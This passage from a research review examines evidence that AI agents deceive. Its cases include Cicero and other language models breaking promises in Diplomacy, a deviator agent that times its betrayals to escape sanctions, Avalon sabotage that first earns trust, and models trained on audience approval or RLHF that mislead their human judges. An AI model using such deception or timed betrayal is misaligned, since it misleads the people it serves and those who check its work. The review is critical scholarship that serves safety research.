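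The North Sea example is harder to reconcile with what Lewis wrote. If England left itself exposed because it believed the promise, the promise was a deceptive signal in the functional sense. But the order of the messages doesn't prove premeditation. Cicero evaluated its messages only in terms of the current turn's moves and never planned a series of messages. The promise also applied only if somebody else invaded, so the plan for the turn may not have determined what the dialogue model wrote about it. The model may have reassured England because people in France's position usually do. Researchers could learn more from the intent behind each message, which would show whether the promise contradicted Cicero's plan at the time.

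Park and colleagues conclude that AI systems can learn to deceive even when their developers try to make them honest. That is a fair conclusion if learning includes imitation, but these examples don't show that rewarding victory contributed to the deception. The examples also can't show how often Cicero deceived people, because Park and colleagues picked them out of the transcripts.

The essay *We need to talk about Cicero* complains that the original paper mentioned no misbehaviour. This is slightly unfair, because Bakhtin and colleagues did write that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. But they treated these messages as mistakes that hurt its play, and didn't discuss whether some had misled opponents to its advantage.

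Some of those involved thought that lying hurt Cicero's results. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* quotes Andrew Goff, an expert player who worked with the team, as saying that Cicero "performs better when it doesn't lie" and had learned this as the best human players do. If Cicero does perform better when it doesn't lie, rewarding messages for winning might have made it more honest. But Goff gives no figures, and his claim that Cicero learned this is misleading, because its honesty came from the way its designers tied messages to plans.

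### How often Cicero broke its word

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) provides the rates that the transcripts lack. It reports 24 games in which two to four people played and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. This time, the people knew they were playing against a program. Cicero won 20 of the games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had the same chance of winning.

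Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to translate each message into the moves it committed the sender to, then compared those moves with the sender's final orders. They counted a message as a broken commitment if the sender didn't make a promised move.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
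| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

The detector is crude. In a check of 4,792 messages, it flagged 39, of which experts confirmed 20 (a precision of 0.51), and it missed another 8. It wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the messages whose senders kept their word. If it made errors at the same rate for every kind of sender, the true figures would be about 0.5% for Cicero's messages to people and 1.6% for people's messages to each other, so the gap would be wider than measured. But the detector sometimes misread short agreements such as "Sure". If people send more of these than Cicero does, some of the gap comes from the detector's errors.

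Cicero also sent nearly twice as many messages as people did, about 205 per seat in each game compared with about 107. The detector found nearly the same number of broken commitments per seat, 1.3 by Cicero and 1.4 by people. Cicero looks more reliable per message partly because it sent so many messages.

These results don't rule out the kind of deception that Park and colleagues describe, because the detector recognises only promises about particular moves. It misses a player who falsely agrees to an alliance, and it would probably also have missed a conditional promise to defend England. But the results are evidence against the idea that Cicero was unusually treacherous for a Diplomacy player.

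The people in these games thought otherwise. They marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, but only 7.1% of those from other people. However, they were poor at detecting lies. Human senders labelled 45 of their own messages to other people as lies, and the recipients spotted five, when marking the same number of messages at random would have caught about three. By the end of a game, players could usually tell which opponents were Cicero, so they may have distrusted it because it was a program. They did treat it differently, labelling 5.3% of their own messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2.0% of those to people.

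Cicero wasn't very persuasive either. When it suggested a move that a person hadn't been planning, the person made the move 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when the suggestion came from another person. Jonathan May, who worked on the study, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

Cicero's strength lay in its moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. They varied whether the messages were normal, limited to game moves, or drawn at random from old games. The best kind of message gained a copy only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did, a difference that could easily be chance, while playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. If messages affect the result so little, rewarding victory would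 put only weak pressure on what an agent writes, whether honest or deceptive. The pressure might be stronger in games against people, who respond to messages differently.

### General-purpose models and their promises

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had language models play the game with no special training. The tested model always played France, usually against six copies of a smaller model. The researchers measured how often France broke its promises in eight games for each of four models. The average rate ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2.

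These figures come from two copies of GPT-4o. One picked out promises from the messages, and the other decided whether the next set of orders kept them. The first was told to count phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as commitments, and the second was told to count a failure to act as a breach, along with direct and indirect attacks. In a check on 50 messages, three GPT-4o judges with different randomness settings agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Since all three were the same model, they could also have made the same mistakes.

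The table shows the share of each kind of promise that the judges counted as broken.

| Model | Defence or non-aggression | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood the strategic cost of their promises and broke the ones that would have restricted them most. Incompetence explains much of the pattern equally well. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it has to write a correct order. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. The prompt listed the ways a model's own units could support each other, but the model had to work out how to support another player's units. The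 prompt also told the model that it wouldn't see the full negotiations when writing its orders, so it had to record any promises in a summary. A model that forgot a promise or got the order wrong would count as having betrayed its ally.

The neutrality column is therefore better evidence of betrayal, and in that column Kimi K2 broke its word about three times as often as Gemini. In one game, Kimi K2 threatened war unless Italy withdrew two armies. Italy complied, but Kimi K2 invaded three movement turns later. In its private diary, Kimi K2 had noted that its army was well placed to threaten Italy and that moving on Rome would disrupt Italy's southern holdings. The diary shows that the attack was deliberate, but not that Kimi K2 already meant to attack when it made its offer. To establish that, researchers would need to compare each promise with the model's private plans at the time. The prompt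 asked for this information by telling models to record the moves they had agreed to and whether they intended to make them.

These rates can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76%. Duffy and colleagues divided the number of broken promises by the number of promises, whereas Wongkamjan and colleagues divided it by the number of all messages, including greetings and questions. If only one in fifty of Cicero's messages to people had contained a promise, the same 53 broken promises would be 38% of its promises. The two studies also used different detectors and different definitions of a promise, and Cicero's opponents included people.

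None of the four models had trained on the game, so their rates measure elicitation rather than the effects of training. The prompt told them to pursue world domination and "Expand aggressively". Duffy and colleagues mention two other language-model agents that did train on Diplomacy: DipLLM, which needed little fine-tuning, and Richelieu, which learned through self-play. Comparing how well Richelieu kept its promises before and after self-play would test more directly whether competition selects for betrayal.

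There are only hints as to whether competitive training would select for deception in Diplomacy. Kimi K2 broke the most promises and scored 40.6 on a measure that combines survival, territory and early victory. Gemini broke the fewest and scored 39.5, a difference well within the margin of error. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points when the players could not talk to each other, and by a negligible 0.65 when they could. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with its allies made it reluctant to take their territory. If so, training that rewarded only the score might remove that reluctance.

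Lying also had some success in Duffy and colleagues' single-round negotiation experiment. They had a model play Turkey, with every other power hostile to it, and told it which method to use to win them over. Lies persuaded another power to stop treating Turkey as an enemy in 11% of cases, while appeals to reason, fairness or empathy had almost no effect. Sincere apologies also worked markedly better than those appeals. The other powers were all copies of Mistral Small, which had no chance to learn from being deceived.

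## Promises, memory and punishment

The powers that Turkey lied to could do nothing about it afterwards, because the negotiation lasted a single round. When the same agents meet repeatedly, a victim can remember a broken promise and refuse the next deal or retaliate. An agent must then weigh the immediate gain from breaking its word against the later losses.

### When a promise is worth keeping

Suppose an agent gains *g* once by breaking a promise, and its partner responds by withdrawing its cooperation for good, which costs the agent *v* in every later round. After each round, play continues with probability *d*. The next round happens with probability *d*, the one after with probability *d*², and so on, so the agent's expected loss is

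*dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* + … = *dv*/(1 − *d*).

The agent does at least as well by keeping the promise when this expected loss is at least *g*, which means *d* must be at least *g*/(*g* + *v*). With *g* = 3 and *v* = 1, *d* must be at least 0.75. At that value the agent can expect three more rounds on average, and losing 1 in each cancels the gain of 3 from breaking the promise.

The condition assumes that the partner always notices a breach and never forgives it. If the partner notices only half of all breaches, the expected loss halves, and *d* must be at least 6/7 (about 0.86). If it notices every breach but resumes cooperation after two rounds, the agent loses at most 2, so a gain of 3 is always worth taking.

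The threat of losing future cooperation no longer makes agents keep their promises if they know which round is last. Suppose a game ends after round ten. In round ten there is no later cooperation to lose, so both agents break their promises. In round nine, each expects the other to break its promise in round ten whatever happens, so both have no reason to keep their promises then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Real agents may not think that far ahead, but a learner may reach the same result through training alone. If every training game has the same number of rounds, reward will first favour betrayal in the last round and then, once partners expect that, in the round before.

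The stakes may also vary from round to round. If *d* is 0.9 and *v* is 1, the expected loss from breaking a promise is 9, so an agent should keep its promise when breaking it would gain 3 and break it when that would gain 12. Repeated play can therefore favour an agent that is honest nearly all the time but betrays its partner when the most is at stake.

### Wasps that test each other's faces

The threat of punishment works only if somebody carries it out, and attacking a cheat is risky and takes effort. Paper wasps show how the attacker can still benefit. *Polistes dominulus* queens have black markings on their faces, and queens whose markings are more broken up tend to be dominant. Growing the markings doesn't clearly take extra resources, so some other trade-off must keep a weak wasp from growing a strong wasp's face.

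Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, tested whether wasps punish others for dishonest signals. They painted some queens to look like the top quarter of the population, and gave some a hormone treatment that makes wasps behave more dominantly. Each queen then spent two hours with an unaltered stranger of about the same size, for a total of 81 contests.

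| Face | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | Little aggression from the rival, stable ranks |
| Made to look stronger | Unaltered | More aggression from the rival, ranks more likely to reverse |
| Unaltered | Made more dominant | Little aggression, but contests more likely to end without a winner |
| Made to look stronger | Made more dominant | Little aggression, stable ranks |

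The rivals seem to have reacted to the mismatch rather than to the face, since painted queens that also behaved like strong ones had no trouble. Tibbetts and Izzo argue that the rival fights the cheat out of self-interest. If a wasp looks strong but behaves weakly, a rival that keeps fighting may discover that it is the stronger of the two and take the higher rank.

In short contests over something of little value, wasps rely on a rival's facial badge even when it is false, but they test it when more is at stake. A false badge could therefore still benefit a wasp in minor contests.

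Bachmann, Cortesi and colleagues (2017), in *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, found a similar reaction in the Princess of Burundi cichlid, whose facial stripe is dark when the fish is dominant and fades when it loses a fight. They artificially darkened or paled the stripe and showed each fish its mirror image, so that the opponent was always its own size. They report that the fish retaliated against false signals, whereas the darkened reflection should have drawn the fewest attacks if a dark stripe merely frightened other fish. They conclude that this punishment helps keep the stripe honest. But the altered stripes were darker or paler than any on the control fish, so the fish may just have been attacking a face that looked odd.

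### Contracts in Diplomacy

The rules of Diplomacy don't enforce promises, so only the other players can punish someone who breaks one. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) built agents that punish broken promises and measured the effect.

The researchers started with neural networks that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning. They froze these networks and added procedures for making contracts about the coming turn. In the simpler version, two players could agree not to attack each other, while in the more detailed version they could agree on every move each would make. An agent judged a contract by simulating the next turn with and without it. When choosing among detailed contracts, it looked for the one that gave the highest product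 of the two players' gains in their chance of winning. A contract that raised those chances by 2 and 3 percentage points (a product of 6) would beat one that raised them by 4 and 1 (a product of 4).

At first the contracts were binding. Agents that could make detailed contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents with the same networks. Agents that could make only peace agreements won up to 1.56 times as often.

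Kramár and colleagues then introduced "deviators", which negotiated in the same way but could break their contracts. The simple kind chose its moves as if it had never signed anything. A more calculating kind worked out its best move on the assumption that its partner would keep the contract, and broke the contract whenever that move seemed better. The calculating deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word. The researchers wrote this behaviour by hand, so the result shows that a reward for winning would favour breaking promises, but not that training produced the behaviour.

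Two kinds of agent defended themselves. One refused all further contracts with a player that had broken a contract with it. The other imposed a sanction, meaning a cost that other agents impose on one caught breaking an agreement. For the rest of the game, it chose moves that maximised

*V*ᵢ − *αV*ⱼ,

where *V*ᵢ is its own chance of winning, *V*ⱼ is the violator's, and *α*, which the researchers set to 1, is the weight it puts on harming the violator. Suppose one move would raise its own chance by 2 points and leave the violator's alone, while another would raise its own by 1 point and cut the violator's by 3. The first scores 2 and the second scores 4, so the agent gives up a point of its own to inflict the loss.

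Refusing to deal with violators greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. Sanctions worked even better, and when sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, the deviators won much less often than the sanctioning agents. This happened even though agents didn't share information about who had cheated. Each reacted only to breaches of its own contracts, so a deviator kept the trust of every player it had not yet betrayed.

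### A deviator that learned to wait

The deviators did badly against sanctions partly because they broke contracts for even a slight advantage, which provoked retaliation early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore optimised a deviator to choose when to start breaking contracts. This "Learned Deviator" kept all its contracts until a turn when the immediate gain from a breach was above one threshold and its partners' ability to retaliate was below another. From then on it broke contracts whenever that looked profitable. For the second threshold, a partner also counted as little threat if it was so dominant that it would probably attack anyway. The researchers tested many pairs of thresholds, each in more than 40,000 games against six sanctioning agents, and kept the pair that won most often.

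| | Peace agreements | Detailed contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Wins in games with a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over sanctioning agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |

A 1.7% advantage is tiny. If every game had one winner, the deviator would win about 145 games in 1,000 and each opponent about 143. The deviator won more than half of the games in which it broke a contract, but much of that success probably reflects when it chose to break it.

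The condition for repeated play predicts this. Late in a game, a player who breaks a promise has few turns left in which to lose anything by it, and a weak partner can do little harm in those turns. Kramár and colleagues note that human players also tend to keep their promises until one crucial betrayal near the end.

The sanctions reduced this deviator's breaches to about one contract in 500, making it almost completely truthful by the usual count. But that count gives a trivial promise the same weight as one that decides the game. A developer who tested such an agent on a few hundred ordinary agreements might well see no breach.

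The deviator also had very little room to learn, because its networks stayed frozen and the search adjusted only the two thresholds. It couldn't learn, for example, to propose contracts that would leave a partner exposed ten turns later, or to provoke one rival into punishing another. An agent that trained all of its behaviour against sanctions might find ways to cheat that gained it much more than 1.7%, or it might find that honesty always worked better.

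The sanctioning agents could not learn either, although they had an incentive to stop punishing. A wasp that tests a false badge may gain rank, whereas an agent that punishes sacrifices some of its own chance of winning. The sacrifice is small while deviators are rare, because there is hardly anyone to punish. As deviators become more common, it grows, and an agent does better by leaving the punishing to others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was close to an equilibrium but not at one. If the agents kept learning, they might gradually stop punishing or start breaking contracts themselves. The researchers suggest that having the same agents play many games together might help, because a betrayal at the end of one game would still have consequences in the next.

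### Language models with a second chance

Several studies from 2026 gave language models a record of how others had behaved. None trained the models, so the studies measure what repeated play elicits.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds of six games. In each round, an agent privately wrote a plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then chose its action. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and gave each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5, which it saw again in the next round. The prompts never stated the number of rounds, so knowing which round was last could not undermine cooperation.

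In one game, five diners split a bill equally. Each gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. If only one orders the expensive dish, that diner gets 6.8. Breaking a promise to order the cheap dish can therefore gain a diner 3.8 once. If the others retaliate by ordering the expensive dish from then on, the diner gets 1 less in every later round, so keeping the promise is worthwhile when *d* is at least 3.8/4.8, or 0.79. Over ten rounds, a diner who broke the promise in the first would gain 3.8 in that round and lose 9 over the other nine.

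In another game, each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a public pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. Each player ends with 5 tokens if nobody contributes and 7.5 if everyone contributes all five. The table shows how groups of identical models behaved in the first and last rounds.

| Game and model | Broken announcements, first round | Last round | Average payoff, first round | Last round |
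|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diners, GPT-5.2 | 90% | 92% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Diners, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 21% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Diners, Llama 4 Maverick | 96% | 98% | 2.96 | 3.00 |
| Public pool, GPT-5.2 | 97% | 5% | 5.12 | 5.03 |
| Public pool, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 8% | 5.00 | 6.07 |
| Public pool, Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 90% | 5.99 | 5.21 |

Broken announcements are a poor measure of deception. The GPT diners kept announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, but their trust in one another stayed close to the minimum, so their announcements had become babbling and can hardly have misled anyone after the first round. The Llama diners broke nearly every announcement, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, and they did best of all.

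Greater honesty didn't always bring more cooperation either. The Claude diners mostly stopped making false promises but kept ordering the expensive dish. In the public pool, the GPT agents ended up truthfully announcing that they would contribute almost nothing. Only the Claude agents became both more honest and more generous there, and their payoffs imply they were each contributing about two tokens by the end.

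Experience sometimes made models less reliable. In a game where at least one player has to volunteer for the benefit of the rest, GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements in the first round and 33% in the last. By contrast, Claude never broke an announcement in a game where everyone did best by making the same maximum effort, which left little conflict of interest and so no reason to break one.

When the diners broke their announcements, they had usually planned to. In the GPT and Llama groups, more than 96% of the breaches matched an earlier private plan to say one thing and do another. But the prompt may have invited such plans, because it asked for the planned action and the planned announcement separately and told agents to maximise their own outcome. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a single-round companion study, reports that most models broke promises without recognising it in their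 written reasoning. The researchers assigned the announcements in that experiment, so the models may not have treated them as their own promises.

### Losing to honest opponents

Shi and colleagues also mixed the models. A single Llama diner who announced first among four GPT diners averaged 0.82 per round, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude diners, it averaged 0.02, while the others averaged 2.62. The researchers attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments and adjusting its own choice to them, while GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding.

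This explanation fits the group with GPT, whose agents were deceptive 79% of the time, but it fits the group with Claude poorly. The payoffs there are what we would expect if the Claude diners always ordered the expensive dish and the Llama diner ordered the cheap one about half the time. But the Claude diners were deceptive only 14% of the time, so they must usually have announced the expensive dish openly. Llama seems to have lost mainly because it kept ordering the cheap dish even when the others had said they would order the expensive one. Its record of earlier rounds didn't protect it, and it did worse against the more honest opponents.

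The researchers say that Claude and GPT diners in mixed groups learned to announce the expensive dish truthfully by the fourth round. This cannot be true of every mixed group, because in one of them deception among the GPT diners averaged 76% over the ten rounds. If it had stopped by the fourth round, the average could have been at most 30%.

### Reputation and better-timed betrayal

Having a reputation might make agents more honest, or agents might learn to save their lies for when they matter most. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, provide some evidence that it makes them more honest. In their game, twenty copies of gpt-5-mini build up industry and armies while using up a shared natural resource. Each agent can announce whom it will attack next turn, or that it will attack nobody.

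Agents' next actions failed to match 44% of their announcements when the prompt did not mention lying, and 65% when it permitted lying. Showing agents a record of their neighbours' past truthfulness barely changed the overall mismatch rate, but it reduced how often they promised peace and then attacked. Such betrayals were already rare, making up between 0.4% and 2% of announcements. Most mismatches were threats that an agent didn't carry out, or attacks on a different neighbour from the one it had named.

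Reputation should matter most for promises of peace, because a neighbour that believes a false promise may leave itself undefended, while an empty threat does less harm. Some of the mismatches were probably not lies, since agents announced their attacks a turn in advance and the situation could change before they acted. The same problem arose with Cicero's broken promises.

Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had copies of GPT-5.1 play repeated games of Avalon, a game in which a hidden evil side tries to sabotage missions. After each game, the players learned everyone's role and wrote notes about one another, which they could read in later games. The evil side won 40 of 60 games when players had this memory and 48 of 60 when they didn't. Memory may have helped the good side, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Ellawela doesn't report whether memory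 changed how often players lied, and the prompt told evil players to deceive.

It did find better-timed sabotage when models reasoned for longer. Evil players let early missions succeed to earn trust, then sabotaged a later one, in 36% of five-player games with brief reasoning and in 9 of 12 games with longer reasoning. All 12 of those games included memory, so they can't show whether memory contributed to this strategy. The results do suggest that more capable reasoning could make deception less frequent early on and more damaging later.

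In a series of 50 games with the same five players, reputations also affected whom the players trusted. By the twentieth game, two players had received the most favourable descriptions, such as "trustworthy" and "straightforward". In the remaining games, they went on 46% more missions than the two players with the fewest such descriptions. But all five were copies of one model, and the game assigned their roles at random each time, so a good reputation carried little information about which side a player was on. A trusted player who drew an evil role could use that trust to get onto a mission and sabotage it. Some players noticed this danger. In game 35, one warned that relying on past games "can be a trap" if a trusted player had turned evil this time.

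## Competing for an audience's choice

Avalon players learn after each game who the saboteurs were, so they can distrust those players next time. A shopper who reads two product descriptions usually chooses once and may never learn that one contained a false claim. Sellers, politicians and influencers can already use language models to write their messages, and an obvious way to improve such a model is to train it on the messages people preferred.

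El and Zou (2025) tested this kind of competition with simulated audiences in *Moloch's Bargain*. They used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each prompt contained the true product description, biography or article and an instruction to stay faithful to it.

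The model wrote two messages about each item. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people, and the published examples of these people are film characters. Each simulated person read both messages without seeing the facts behind them, commented on them and picked one. One training method fine-tuned the model on the messages that most of the audience picked. The other did this and also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

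El and Zou then had each trained model compete with its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task. The audience usually preferred the trained model's messages. GPT-4o checked the messages for five kinds of harm and found most of these harms slightly more often after training. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged.

| Task and harm | Model | Untrained | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
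|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
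| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Only the rows for misrepresentation and disinformation concern false claims. A candidate who promises to "take back" the country may be a demagogue without deceiving anyone. The disinformation check is also narrow because it flags only figures that don't appear in the source. It caught a post that put the death toll of a bombing in Quetta at 80 when the article reported at least 78, but it would miss an invented quotation without a number. A trained model's sales pitch described the "soft and flexible silicone material" of a watch case whose description never mentioned silicone.

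The clearest change is in Qwen's social media posts. About 17 posts in 1,024 contained an unsupported figure before training and about 49 did after it, a rise too large to attribute to chance. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57%, but only from about 9 pitches to 15, which could easily be chance. The number of Llama's posts with an unsupported figure fell from about 80 to 57, even though the audience preferred the posts written after training.

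### Gains and harms from different models

El and Zou's abstract presents the results as three trade-offs, each pairing a gain in success with a rise in harm. In two of them, the gain and the harm come from different trained models.

| Task | Gain in the abstract | Harm in the abstract | Harm in the model that made the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3%: Llama, winners only | Misrepresentation +14.0%: Llama, winners and comments | +5.7% |
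| Elections | 4.9%: Llama, winners and comments | Disinformation +22.3%, populism +12.5%: Qwen, winners only | +26.2%, +8.5% |
| Social media | 7.5%: Qwen, winners and comments | Disinformation +188.6%, unsafe encouragement +16.3%: the same model | +188.6%, +16.3% |

The mismatches sometimes understate the harm. The Llama model that gained 4.9% in the elections task had a larger rise in disinformation than the one in the abstract. The mismatches also hide cases where harm rose but success barely changed. Training on winners raised Qwen's misrepresentation in sales by 57%, while its share of customers hardly changed, at 50.08%. The abstract that El and Zou presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 repeats the same pairs.

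The gains measure how far the trained model's share of the audience's choices exceeded 50%, so "6.3%" means that customers picked its pitch 56.3% of the time. These figures are not increases in total sales or engagement.

The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is especially fragile. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times and averaged the results, but the whole rise comes from one run, which flagged 18 of the untrained Llama's pitches and 28 of the trained model's. The other two runs each flagged 26 pitches from each model.

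A second set of experiments replaced the film characters with short demographic profiles giving age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. Harm increased after training in 13 of the 20 comparisons between a trained and an untrained model, down from 18 with the original audience. Misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, while election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell.

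The results with the new audience also show how much the large percentage increases depend on the untrained model's rate. The untrained Qwen writes its posts without knowing who will read them, so its rate of disinformation should have been about the same in both sets of experiments, but it was 1.66% in one and 2.70% in the other. After training on winners and comments, the rate was 4.79% in both, a rise of 189% from 1.66% and 77% from 2.70%.

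### Did the false claims win the audience?

The rates in the table are too low for giving up honesty to be the main reason for the models' success, despite what the word "bargain" suggests. Even if the whole audience had chosen every Qwen post with an unsupported figure, each would have beaten an even split by only 50 points. These posts made up 4.79% of Qwen's total, so they would have added at most 2.4 points to its share of choices. Its share rose by 7.5 points, so most of the gain came from posts in which the check found nothing wrong. For Llama's sales pitches, the same calculation gives at most 1.3 points of a 5.9-point gain.

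El and Zou also showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products. The readers chose the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its share with the simulated audience. At the rate in the table, only one or two of those 49 pitches would have contained a misrepresentation. The trained model had evidently learned to write pitches that people like better, mostly without making claims that the check counts as false. Vague exaggeration could explain more of its advantage than false claims do. For example, one trained model called the watch case's materials "high-quality", which no buyer could prove wrong.

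Even where false claims clearly became more common, the experiment doesn't show that the audience's preferences selected for them. Fine-tuning a model on its own writing might make it embellish more, whichever drafts the researchers keep. El and Zou could have tested this by training a model on drafts picked at random, but they didn't. They also could have run the GPT-4o check on the training drafts to see whether the preferred ones contained more unsupported figures than the rejected ones. If they did, the audience's choices favoured such figures, but if the numbers were equal, something else caused the rise.

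### The Bidding Arena

False claims were common enough to decide many contracts in the Bidding Arena, the bidding market in *Evolving Deception*. Ying and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios in which neither bidder fully suited the client. In the published example, a clothing brand needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One developer charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges $6,500.

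GPT-4o played the client and judged the bids from the transcript alone. It was instructed to consider whether each bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements. Only a dishonest developer could make that promise, and doing so carried no risk because the client could not ask for references or withhold payment for late work. Human experts who read a sample of the transcripts agreed with GPT-4o's choice 96% of the time, so people in the client's position would probably have made the same mistakes.

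GPT-5 went from winning 6% of contracts to 48% after one revision of its instructions, but there are problems with the 6% figure. It is identical to the figure Ying and colleagues report for a simpler format, in which each bidder submits one proposal. In that format, the two bidders' win rates never add up to more than 16%, although the client had instructions to name a winner. In the format where bidders debate over several turns, the two rates add up to 100%, as they should.

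The procedure for revising instructions uses five-turn sessions. If the post-revision figures come from these sessions, an average bidder would win half of them, and GPT-5's 48% would be about average. Much of its improvement might then come from the change of format.

The deception figures have a similar problem. A bidder that submits one proposal has only one turn, so the share of its turns containing a falsehood must equal the share of its sessions containing one. For GPT-5 before revision, the paper reports 64% of turns and 94% of sessions. At least one of those figures must be wrong or mislabeled, which also casts doubt on the reported rise from 64% to 78% of turns.

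The debates between unrevised models give cleaner evidence on whether deception wins. Ying and colleagues ran seven pairings without mentioning deception in the instructions. The bidder that deceived in more of its turns won most of the contracts in four pairings and lost most of them in the other three. When the instructions allowed deception, the split was again four to three. If deception were the main way to win over this client, the more deceptive bidder should have won most of the contracts in more of the pairings.

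### A stable strategy, and honest bidders that lied

A single round of revision can't test Ying and colleagues' claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy. Only the first bidder revised its instructions, so the result shows at most that a revised bidder did well against an unrevised one. Since most sessions already contained a falsehood, the experiment could hardly show how deception spreads through an honest market.

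The revisions that favoured honesty come closest to testing stability, because they put a bidder with different instructions into a deceptive market. Ying and colleagues ran them with three models in ten scenarios, advising the bidder not to lie because "being caught will ruin your reputation". However, the bidder's basic instructions still allowed it to misrepresent itself, and it had no reputation to lose. Gemini won every time with this guidance, more often than Kimi did when advised to deceive (90%).

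However, Gemini and Kimi bidders told to be honest made over 40% more deceptive claims per session than bidders without guidance, and made them in fewer turns. The paper calls the number of deceptive claims per session deception intensity. But when it discusses the honesty-guided runs, it treats the high figures as a sign of "rhetorical intensity" and concludes that honest bidders have to work harder to persuade. By the paper's own definition, the figures mean that these bidders weren't honest.

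The advice appears to have worked if you look only at the share of turns with a deceptive claim. No run included a bidder that told the truth throughout, so the study doesn't show how such a bidder would fare.

Ying and colleagues also argue that deception wins in the long run because it transfers better to new situations. They took instructions revised in one scenario and tested them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every time with instructions revised to favour deception, while Qwen won 67% of the time with instructions revised to favour honesty. If each scenario counts once, Qwen's two results differ by three contracts. Even with the honesty instructions, Qwen did far better than the unrevised bidders, which won between 11% and 22% of the time.

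### Approval without a rival

Models can learn to mislead an audience even without a competitor. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots. In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is then trained to increase the approval that the second predicts.

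Wen and colleagues first had a model answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One version was trained using a predictor of how people had judged such arguments, and another using a general predictor built from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. The second task was programming. Human testers tend to try a few simple cases, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two simplest of the many available tests.

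They then recruited 35 readers and 10 computing students to judge the outputs. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The table gives percentages before and after training.

| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
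|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific predictor | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena predictor | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

People approved of the trained models' outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, though the outputs were hardly more often correct. In the first row, readers did worse than chance. People put no less effort into checking the trained models' outputs. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests.

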